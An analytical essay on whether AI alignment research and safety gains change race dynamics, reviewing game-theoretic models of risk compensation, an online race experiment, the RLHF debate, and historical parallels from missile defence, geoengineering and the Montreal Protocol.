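*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the states weigh the harm from losing control against the benefits of winning. If they believe the harm would be great enough, each has a selfish reason to pause, whatever the actual harm would be.

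The leader and the follower can also reach different conclusions about the same danger. In one outcome that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower sees a chance to overtake and races. A government convinced that its researchers had solved alignment might start racing even though its unconvinced rival still wanted to pause. Safety results that both sides can check should therefore help cooperation more than results that one side keeps to itself.

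A country may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other may never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational and would prefer to stop together. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster.

Faster monitoring doesn't always make rivals more willing to slow down. At intermediate trust, speeding it up can at first tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which destroys the equilibrium in which both stop early. Speeding it up further restores that equilibrium. A government that visibly spent a lot on safety might also reassure its rival that it takes the danger seriously, but Fudenberg and Koh don't model this kind of signal.

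### Can a shared danger fail to deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is much bleaker, concluding that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race at all. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth nothing, and whoever deploys the technology causes a catastrophe with probability q, which does harm D to each country. A country that expects to win if it races and lose if it waits gets (1−q) − qD from racing and −qD from waiting. The difference is 1−q, however large D is, because the country faces the same expected harm either way.

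In this simple version of the argument, alignment research that lowers q makes racing more attractive, but the country was going to race anyway. The research therefore makes the outcome safer without changing the country's decision.

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what happens when one side holds back. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead regardless, so waiting prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the danger immediately, and its rival can see this and respond. Their assumption seems more realistic when one country has a clear lead and its rival also fears a catastrophe. Tan's fits better when the two are nearly level and progress is secret, or when one government doesn't believe in the danger. In those conditions, Tan would make developers liable for unsafe deployment and have the winner share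 its gains, so that coming second is no longer so bad.

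## Can safer AI lead developers to take more risk?

Even a developer that doesn't intend to slow down must decide how capable a system to deploy and how widely. If alignment research makes systems safer, the developer may respond by deploying a more capable one sooner. This risk compensation could cancel some or all of the research's safety benefit, or even leave overall risk higher than before. It can happen without a race, although competition often makes it worse.

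### Seat belts and racing drivers

The best-known study of risk compensation is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the 1960s the US government made carmakers fit features such as seat belts, dual brakes, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices, but Peltzman estimated that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. He found that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. He argued that this was because people drove safer cars less carefully.

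Later studies found a much smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, which the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. The evidence on cycle helmets is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which men rode faster with a helmet and another in which helmets did not affect speed.

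In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell reports much stronger evidence from NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where going slightly faster may win a driver the race. An airline pilot, by contrast, gains almost nothing by flying recklessly. Trammell also warns against concluding from the road studies that the effect isn't real. Drivers would obviously take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. They may also take a long time to notice that their cars are safer, so a study done too early would miss the response.

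### One developer with no rivals

Trammell's model shows how compensation can arise without any competition. Let C be the capability of the AI that a developer deploys, where zero is the most capable system that carries no risk. Let S be the amount of safety work that other people have done, and k the value the developer puts on life without AI. A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer. If everyone survives, the developer gets C + k, and the chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

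(C + k)·e^(−C/S).

The derivative is zero when C + k = S, so the developer picks C = S − k and the chance of survival is e^(−1 + k/S). If S is below k, the developer doesn't deploy anything risky. With k = 1, more safety work has the following effect.

| Safety work S | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
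| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Without a limit on C, each doubling of safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer accepts this because the extra capability is worth more to it than the lost safety. Its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. In this model, doubling S would let the developer have twice the capability at the same risk. It more than doubles capability instead, because at low levels of capability it had been holding back to protect the life it already had.

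Trammell compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because there was little left to gain by flying dangerously. In the last column of the table, survival likewise falls until the developer reaches the limit and then rises.

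The result depends on k. A developer that thinks life without AI is no better than extinction has k = 0, and its chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. If k is −1, survival is less likely, but safety work raises the chance from 0.14 at S = 1 to 0.29 at S = 4. Such a developer takes enormous risks from the start, so it has less room to take more as safety improves.

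Whatever the exact formula for survival, the result arises mainly because safety work improves the odds of survival more with a highly capable system than with a modest one. Trammell argues that this has to be true on average, since a system with no risk can't become any safer, but it needn't be true of every piece of research. He therefore suggests looking for work that would greatly improve the safety of the system that developers were going to deploy anyway, without doing the same for the stronger one they were afraid to deploy.

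Overconfidence can do more damage than compensation alone. If the developer believes others have done twice as much safety work as they have, then with k = 1 and S = 2 it chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival drops from 0.61 to 0.22. Evaluations that show how little a safety method achieves could therefore save more lives than a modest improvement to the method, and they give the developer no reason to take more risk.

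Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes the converse point, that capability research can lead a reasonable developer to give up more usefulness for safety. If additional usefulness has diminishing value, a developer that already has plenty loses less by giving some up.

One commenter on Trammell's post thought AI developers weren't holding back enough for this effect to matter. If companies go as fast as they can whatever the danger, they have no restraint to relax, and safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time but thought there was a good chance this would change. If companies adopted the pacing that Amodei now proposes, each advance in alignment would give them a reason to hold back less.

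Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI. He expects that the extra risk developers take will usually offset only part of the gain in safety, because they take time to respond and often run into other limits.

### When developers compete

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) adds competition between companies. Each company trades safety against performance, much as the states do in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. A safety breakthrough lets every company build a system as strong as its current one with less risk, or a stronger one with the same risk. A company that doesn't build the stronger system may lose to one that does, so they could all end up as likely to cause a disaster as before.

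Large safety breakthroughs reduce risk more dependably than small ones. At some level of performance, going further becomes prohibitively expensive, and companies that have reached this boundary can only use additional safety gains to become safer. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the interactive version of the model with Trager, concludes that safety research may do the most good when companies don't care about safety, because careless companies are already at the boundary. Fairly careful companies stay well below it, so a small improvement may just encourage them to move closer. A safety method that also helps researchers build stronger systems is an exception, since it moves the boundary itself.

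In some versions of the model, a breakthrough makes a disaster more likely. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It would require the breakthrough to work at every level of performance, and the winner of the competition to depend on performance in one particular way.

Trammell is more worried about a net rise in risk, but his basic model also assumes that safety work carries over to systems of any capability. Alignment methods may well not carry over, especially if MIRI is right that the hardest problems appear only at advanced levels. If a developer knows that a method stops working on stronger systems, the method gives them little reason to build those systems. If they wrongly expect it to keep working, the result is closer to the overconfident case above.

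### Friendly rivals and bitter ones

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states, rather than companies, that learn about a risky technology in steps. In each period, a state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the third step has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states.

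In their example, one state starts a step ahead, and deploying a version one step below the strongest carries a 5% risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their strongest version immediately if its risk is below about 17%. If its risk is above about 20%, both wait, and they deploy the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. The table gives the overall chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's formulas. Where there is more than one equilibrium, it uses the safest, as Stafford and colleagues do.

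| Risk of deploying the strongest version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7% | 27% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |

Research that cuts the risk of the strongest version from 25% to 16% makes the bitter rivals safer, because they were going to deploy it anyway. The same research more than quadruples the overall risk for the milder rivals, because it leads them to deploy a version they had been avoiding. Real governments would probably respond more gradually than the states in this model, which change their behaviour abruptly because they have only a few options.

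In the same table, lowering enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces risk by about 23 percentage points before the research and not at all after it. In this example, safety research on the most powerful systems and friendlier relations are therefore substitutes. Still, Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never raises the overall risk, whereas safety research can raise or lower it. Like Trammell, they suggest that researchers may sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the dangerous one.

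### The alignment tax and cheap chips

Developers can also respond to a change in the price of computing power, and their response depends on the alignment tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ).

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power that go to performance and safety. A, B, α and β describe how productive that computing power is. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means a developer is four times as likely to avoid a disaster as to cause one. θ is the alignment tax, which Jensen and colleagues call a safety tax. The higher it is, the more safety a developer loses with each gain in performance.

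Suppose computing power becomes cheaper and a developer buys four times as much for each purpose. Its safety, measured as the odds of avoiding disaster, is then multiplied by 4^(α−θβ). Let α and β both be 0.5 and let the odds start at 4 to 1, an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 1.5, the chance falls to 74%. If θ is 0.5, it rises to 85%. Safety falls when θ is above α/β, which is 1 here, and rises when θ is below it. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical competitors also change how they divide their computing power, though they checked this numerically over many values and did not prove it.

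Lowering the alignment tax therefore makes today's systems safer, and if the tax falls far enough, growth in computing power starts to favour safety instead of undermining it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one early finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger, but this is far from enough evidence to settle the matter.

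Agreements that limit chips would raise the price of chips. In this model, higher prices make developers safer when the alignment tax is high but less safe when it is low. Lowering the alignment tax and restricting chips would therefore be substitutes, at least as ways to make developers safer. But the model covers only a single contest, so it leaves out the extra time for research that a chip limit could provide.

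### What a limit on capability would change

An agreement that capped capability directly would prevent developers from turning safety gains into stronger systems. Trammell mentions pursuing a cap when safety work is likely to induce a lot of compensation. The table for his model also suggests a conclusion he doesn't draw, that a cap can make safety work more valuable. Raising S from 4 to 8 lowers the chance of survival from 0.47 to 0.42 without a cap, but raises it to 0.69 with a cap of 3. Safety work also makes the cap more valuable. The cap has no effect at S = 4, because the developer would have stopped at 3 anyway, but at S = 8 it adds 0.27 to the chance of survival. The cap and safety work are therefore complements by Edgeworth's definition.

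The cap and safety work stop being complements if the cap is strict enough. With a cap of 1, survival is already 0.78 at S = 4, and doubling the safety work adds only 0.10. A cap of zero leaves no risk for safety work to remove. Alignment research is therefore most valuable under an agreement that still allows systems dangerous enough to need it. The research is less useful during a complete halt, but it would matter again once the halt ended.

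A cap that rises with safety research, as in Plan A, would again let developers offset some of the safety gains by increasing capability. If governments doubled the permitted capability whenever safety work doubled, the chance of survival in Trammell's model would never improve. But they could choose a much safer ratio than the developer would. If they always kept capability at one hundredth of safety work, survival would stay at 99%. Whether further research made anyone safer would then depend on how much extra capability governments allowed after each advance. Companies with stronger models ready to sell would presumably press for enough to offset most of the safety gain.

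All of this assumes that the cap holds. A cap on training computation limits capability only roughly, and developers could offset safety gains in ways the cap doesn't cover, for example by giving existing models access to more sensitive systems.

### An experiment with 338 people

There is little direct evidence on how people respond when a technology race becomes less risky. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired online participants and asked each to play a company in a race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

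A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum setback risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they didn't. Players did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum was only 10%, which looks like risk compensation, but the effect was small. A player who chose Unsafe at the average rate would face a setback risk of about 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If behaviour hadn't changed, the risk in the 10% group would have been 5.6%. By this rough calculation,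 compensation cancelled only about 3% of the safety gain.

Even this small effect is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people in the other two had behaved. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in how the groups behaved is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions that control for nationality and the course of the race.

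The experiment also left players little room to compensate. They could choose Unsafe more often, but they couldn't build anything more dangerous than that option. In that respect they resembled companies near the performance boundary, which the safety-performance model predicts would also offset little. The setback harmed only the winner, whereas an AI disaster would harm people who had no say in the decision. Developers might compensate more if others would suffer part of the harm.

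The rival's behavior mattered more than the level of risk. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the other player had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker. The effect is statistically significant in only one of the four main regressions that include position in the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance. If companies respond to rivals in the same way, reassuring them about what competitors are doing may reduce risk-taking more than warning them about the danger.

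### Did human feedback speed up the race?

The most disputed real case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, developed RLHF partly as a step towards alignment. OpenAI also used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

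Trammell distinguishes two ways that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could have added to the danger. By making models more reliable, it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones, which would be risk compensation. It may also have made the models themselves more capable or easier to sell, and most of the debate has been about the effect on sales.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought RLHF wasn't very important to companies' revenue and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He believed the public had underestimated what language models could do, and that some product was going to correct this sooner or later. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, in which progress would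 be slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once people realised what the models could do.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF stopped ChatGPT from saying the embarrassing things that had ruined earlier chatbots. He estimated ChatGPT's impact at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of it.

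The two were closer than they first seemed. Christiano accepted $10 billion as a plausible share of the $200–500 billion that Habryka thought the world was investing in AI that year. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building such AI. Habryka's range is about as long as one of the waits between model generations that Amodei now wants governments to impose. Both estimates are guesses by people with a stake in the argument, and they cover ChatGPT as a whole, not just RLHF.

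Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, soon provided a rough test. It behaved so erratically with users in early 2023 that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He took this as evidence for his view, because Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF. But at the time this was an outsider's guess, and Bing also differed from ChatGPT because it could search the web.

*What just happened?*, a more recent essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, supports Habryka's view. It cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. The essay treats the larger model as one trained on good examples, which is the alternative Christiano had in mind. If so, the finding is better evidence than Sydney that RLHF improved quality. It still doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's success came from quality, because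 OpenAI already sold access to a similar model that followed instructions, and the free, simple chat window made the technology popular.

The essay's criticism of the overhang argument is harder to answer. Safety researchers used the argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back later. If they speed up every input, nothing will be left to hold progress back. The essay leaves open whether faster progress has been bad for the world, but argues that "alignment research" no longer reliably means work that makes AI safer.

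Habryka also worried that regulation would be much harder to pass once Microsoft and Google were both racing. Another commenter replied that large companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, and that sudden breakthroughs could turn the public in favour of regulation. A cap on capability would keep companies from using safety gains to build stronger models, but it couldn't prevent this kind of side effect. Alignment research that helps to sell AI changes which companies have a stake in the rules before governments have agreed on any.

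## When have technical fixes weakened political cooperation, and when have they helped it?

Technical alignment could change what governments are willing to agree on, as earlier technologies have. Critics have blamed missile defence for wrecking arms control, and some fear that cooling the planet artificially would weaken efforts to cut emissions. But substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals get part of the credit for the Montreal Protocol, one of the most successful environmental treaties.

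A technology and a political outcome often appear together without one causing the other, so the most useful evidence comes from periods when the technology stayed much the same while the politics changed.

### Why the superpowers limited their defences

In 1967 the United States proposed that both superpowers strictly limit their defences against ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union didn't want to negotiate about defences alone and suggested including offensive weapons. Talks began in November 1969, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

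Banning a purely defensive weapon can make sense because a country facing a missile defence has a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The two governments accepted this reasoning in the treaty's preamble (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

A missile defence can do harm if a rival overestimates it. Suppose Soviet planners want to be sure that 500 warheads would reach their targets. If they think an American shield might stop 80% of warheads, they need 2,500. If the shield would in fact stop only 10%, 2,250 would get through, and the United States would be in far more danger than if it had never built the shield.

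### The dispute over laboratories

President Reagan reopened the question of missile defence in 1983 by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. SDI became the main obstacle to a deal in October 1986, when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons.

The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* is the Soviet record of how the talks ended. Reagan's final offer was that both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, halving their strategic weapons in the first five and eliminating their ballistic missiles in the next five. After that, either could deploy defences. Reagan then asked whether they might get rid of all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev was willing.

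But Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI tests to the laboratory for those ten years, and Reagan refused. Both said giving way would ruin them at home. Reagan had promised Americans that SDI would continue. Gorbachev expected to be called a fool in Moscow if the United States could test its shield in space and have it ready just as the last Soviet missiles disappeared.

This timing helps explain why such a doubtful technology mattered so much. As two rivals disarm, even a poor defence becomes more useful to the country that owns it. A shield that can stop 100 warheads would stop only 5% of an attack with 2,000, but half of an attack with 200.

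SDI clearly broke up the Reykjavik meeting, but it may not have been what prevented nuclear abolition. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006) reports that Soviet scientists had already told Gorbachev that decoys and multiple warheads could defeat the shield easily and cheaply, if it ever worked at all. By 30 October, Gorbachev was ready to allow tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, though not in space. By then the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and American generals were objecting that giving up ballistic missiles would require huge spending on conventional forces. Any agreement would have had to overcome this opposition even without SDI.

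Reagan also offered to share SDI with the Soviet Union, which in principle would have let it defend both countries. Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the United States wouldn't even share milking machines.

### Treaties signed despite missile defence

Over the next year, SDI continued but the Soviet position changed. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the Soviets had tied every kind of nuclear arms control to ending SDI. On 26 February 1987, the veteran Soviet politician Andrei Gromyko suggested to the Politburo that they negotiate medium-range missiles separately (the notes are in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*). Two days later, a Soviet negotiator told the Americans that Gorbachev had decided to do so. In December, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the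 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and lasted until 2019.

SDI had therefore blocked this treaty only while the Soviet leadership chose to link the two. The test is imperfect, because a shield against long-range missiles matters less to a deal on medium-range ones. START I, signed in July 1991, is better evidence because it cut long-range weapons while the American programme was still running, though in a reduced form.

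On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from developing effective defences. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences.

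In November 2001, a month before the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, Bush and Putin both promised large cuts in their nuclear arsenals. *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* (Kile, 2002) found that the withdrawal didn't undermine these promises. The two presidents turned them into the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002, less than three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. The new treaty limited each country to 1,700–2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012, nearly two-thirds fewer than before.

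But the Moscow Treaty required little of either country. Bush had already announced the American cuts and was prepared to make them without Russia. The limit took effect on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. The treaty also had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which were due to end in 2009. Missile defence didn't stop the two countries from promising what they already intended to do, but that is a weak test of whether it harmed cooperation.

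Meanwhile, the withdrawal led Russia to abandon a more demanding agreement, START II, which the two countries had signed in 1993. It would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Multiple warheads are a cheap way to overwhelm a defence, and Russia had made START II conditional on keeping the ABM Treaty. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The agreement had never come into force, so it might have failed anyway. Russia's response had been mild in 2001, but in 2018 Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal.

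In 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START while openly disagreeing about missile defence. Russia declared that the treaty could work only if the United States didn't build up its missile defences, and that a build-up could be grounds for leaving (the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Statement of the Russian Federation Concerning Missile Defense* (2010)). The American position, given in *The New START Treaty*, was that the treaty didn't meaningfully restrict missile defences of any kind. Both governments could accept this disagreement because American defences were then too small to threaten Russia's arsenal.

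Missile defence damaged political cooperation most when the Soviets feared that it might one day work, and least when Russia was confident that it wouldn't. Even in the Soviet case, it did this damage only in combination with domestic politics.

### Would geoengineering reduce the effort to cut emissions?

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, most likely with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. It wouldn't remove the carbon dioxide that causes warming and makes the oceans more acidic. Critics worry that governments and voters would see it as a reason to stop cutting emissions. Adaptation, such as building sea walls, raises a similar worry, but it mainly protects the places that pay for it.

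The economist Scott Barrett's 1994 theory of environmental treaties helps explain the worry. Its central problem, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023), is that each country pays for its own pollution cuts but all countries benefit, so each would like to leave the work to the others. No world government can force them to take part. Barrett concluded that large agreements arise only when cuts are cheap, and that countries would then make many of the cuts even without an agreement.

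A simple version of this problem shows why different fixes have different effects. Let ten countries each cut emissions by q, at a cost of cq²/2. Every unit that any country cuts is worth b to each of the ten. If all make the same cut, each country's payoff is

10bq − cq²/2.

A country acting alone cuts until the next unit would cost it more than it gains, so it chooses q = b/c. Suppose b and c are both 1 at first, so each country would cut 1 unit alone, and a treaty sets each country's cut at 5 units.

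| Technical fix | Gain to a country if all ten comply | Gain to a country that leaves while nine comply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 8.0 |
| Cuts cost half as much | 24.8 | 2.3 |
| Warming does half as much harm to everyone | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Warming does half as much harm to this country only | 7.9 | 10.1 |

The first column compares the treaty with each country acting alone. Halving the cost of cuts makes the treaty slightly less valuable, because countries would cut more without it, but greatly reduces the temptation to leave. A trade penalty worth 3 would be enough to hold the treaty together. Halving the harm from warming increases the temptation to leave and removes most of the treaty's value, which is the argument for fearing geoengineering. In the last row, a country that has adapted would gain more by leaving than it gets from the whole agreement.

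Geoengineering or adaptation could still leave everyone better off if it made warming half as harmful, even if the treaty failed. The danger is that a fix might work less well than expected, or leave other damage untouched, after countries have stopped cutting emissions.

Geoengineering also differs from adaptation because one country could cool the whole planet. The country that wants the most cooling could impose it on the rest, and economists call such a country a "free driver". Countries would then need an agreement on who decides how much to cool the planet, even if they no longer wanted one to cut emissions.

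### What happens when people hear about geoengineering?

No country has deployed solar geoengineering at scale, so researchers can't yet observe its political effects. They have instead tested whether learning about it makes people care less about emissions.

In April 2024, a preregistered survey experiment gave 2,509 Americans different information about climate change and asked about eight policies to cut emissions. People who read about both geoengineering and the importance of cutting emissions supported the policies 0.05 standard deviations more than people who read about neither. That difference would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 52nd, and it could easily be due to chance. A fall in support of more than about 0.01 standard deviations is outside the margin of error.

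In the same experiment, the effects on beliefs were clearer. Information about geoengineering lowered people's confidence that technology could solve global warming without large cuts in emissions (by 0.14 standard deviations). It also made them more likely to think that failing to cut emissions would lead to the use of harmful, unproven technologies (by 0.20 standard deviations).

People's survey answers may differ from their behavior, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo gave participants real money that they could donate to climate charities, and recorded whether they clicked on links to climate petitions (*Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, 2024). The study of 2,284 Americans found no significant effect on these choices or on stated support for a carbon tax, and its tests gave evidence against a meaningfully large effect. A larger experiment, with about 340,000 people on Facebook,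 found little or no effect on support for an environmental charity unless the message used extreme framings or messengers.

Some studies found that learning about geoengineering increased support for climate policy, contrary to what critics feared. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax. Those who had read about geoengineering were significantly more likely to support the tax. The increase came from people with egalitarian and communitarian views. The main analysis adjusts for answers that people gave after reading the information, which can bias the comparison, so this result is less secure than the findings of no effect.

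Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that support for cutting emissions fell when people read a very optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that little more would need to be done about climate change. A more moderate description had no such effect. So there is some basis for the fear that technical fixes crowd out support for other action, but the effect seems to depend on people hearing that the problem is nearly solved.

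These experiments are good evidence about members of the public who read a paragraph or two, but much weaker evidence about how a government would behave if it had a working system and an oil industry asking for relief. In another experiment by Andrews and colleagues (2022), participants who had to make policy decisions expected other people to cut emissions less because of geoengineering, but the study found no evidence that people did. If diplomats make the same mistake, they might hold back a useful technology or distrust a partner for no good reason.

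### What DuPont did about CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard chemicals for refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foams and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The largest producer was the American company DuPont, which had about half of the US capacity to make CFCs and almost a quarter of the world's.

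According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious danger, but it resisted regulation in the meantime. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 anyway. By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for CFCs, but all proved too toxic or too expensive. When the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules and scientific estimates of ozone loss fell, DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

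In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. DuPont reviewed the evidence in the summer of 1986 and announced its support for international limits on CFCs that September. The company also expected tougher American rules if it did nothing. International rules would apply to its European competitors too, and would create a market for substitutes that were harder to make and more profitable than CFCs. The European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough.

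In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. In March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three US senators to stop producing them. A scientific panel then reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Three weeks after the refusal, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont announced that it would stop production as substitutes became available.

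### Did the substitutes produce the treaty, or the treaty the substitutes?

Many people attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to the fact that substitutes for CFCs were already available. Maxwell and Briscoe hold a moderate version of this view. They think DuPont could support the treaty because producers had identified promising alternatives by the early 1980s, but they also stress the political shock of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic rules.

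The dates are evidence against a simple account in which the technology came before companies' cooperation. Companies knew about the main candidate substitutes around 1981 but dropped them because they expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. When DuPont changed its position in 1986, the forecast was that substitutes for the two main CFCs would cost five to ten times as much. A fall in the cost of substitutes therefore doesn't explain why companies began to cooperate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, company officials still thought in March 1988 that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away.

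Dugoua tested the reverse explanation by comparing US patents that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes with patents that mentioned industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average. A second method, which grouped the substitutes together and built a closer comparison, gave an increase of about 135%. The number of scientific articles on the substitutes also rose sharply.

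Dugoua found that patents for the substitutes rose gradually over several years after governments signed the protocol. If companies had already invented the substitutes and kept them secret until there was a market, we would expect a rush of patents right after the signing. Patents also rose for substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never see, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation.

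There is strong evidence that most of the development work came after 1987, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused it. News about the ozone layer was getting worse at the same time, and it affected CFC substitutes but not the comparison chemicals. Companies that read the March 1988 report might have expected strict rules even without the protocol. Dugoua's estimates also include the effects of later amendments and national laws. Still, the abandoned research of 1981 suggests that companies wouldn't have done the work without some prospect of regulation, because nobody would buy a refrigerant at five times the price while the cheap one was legal.

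The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and included a threat to ban trade in goods made with them. A company that invested in substitutes could therefore be fairly confident that foreign rivals wouldn't undercut it. This made the threat of regulation more believable than a promise by one government would have been.

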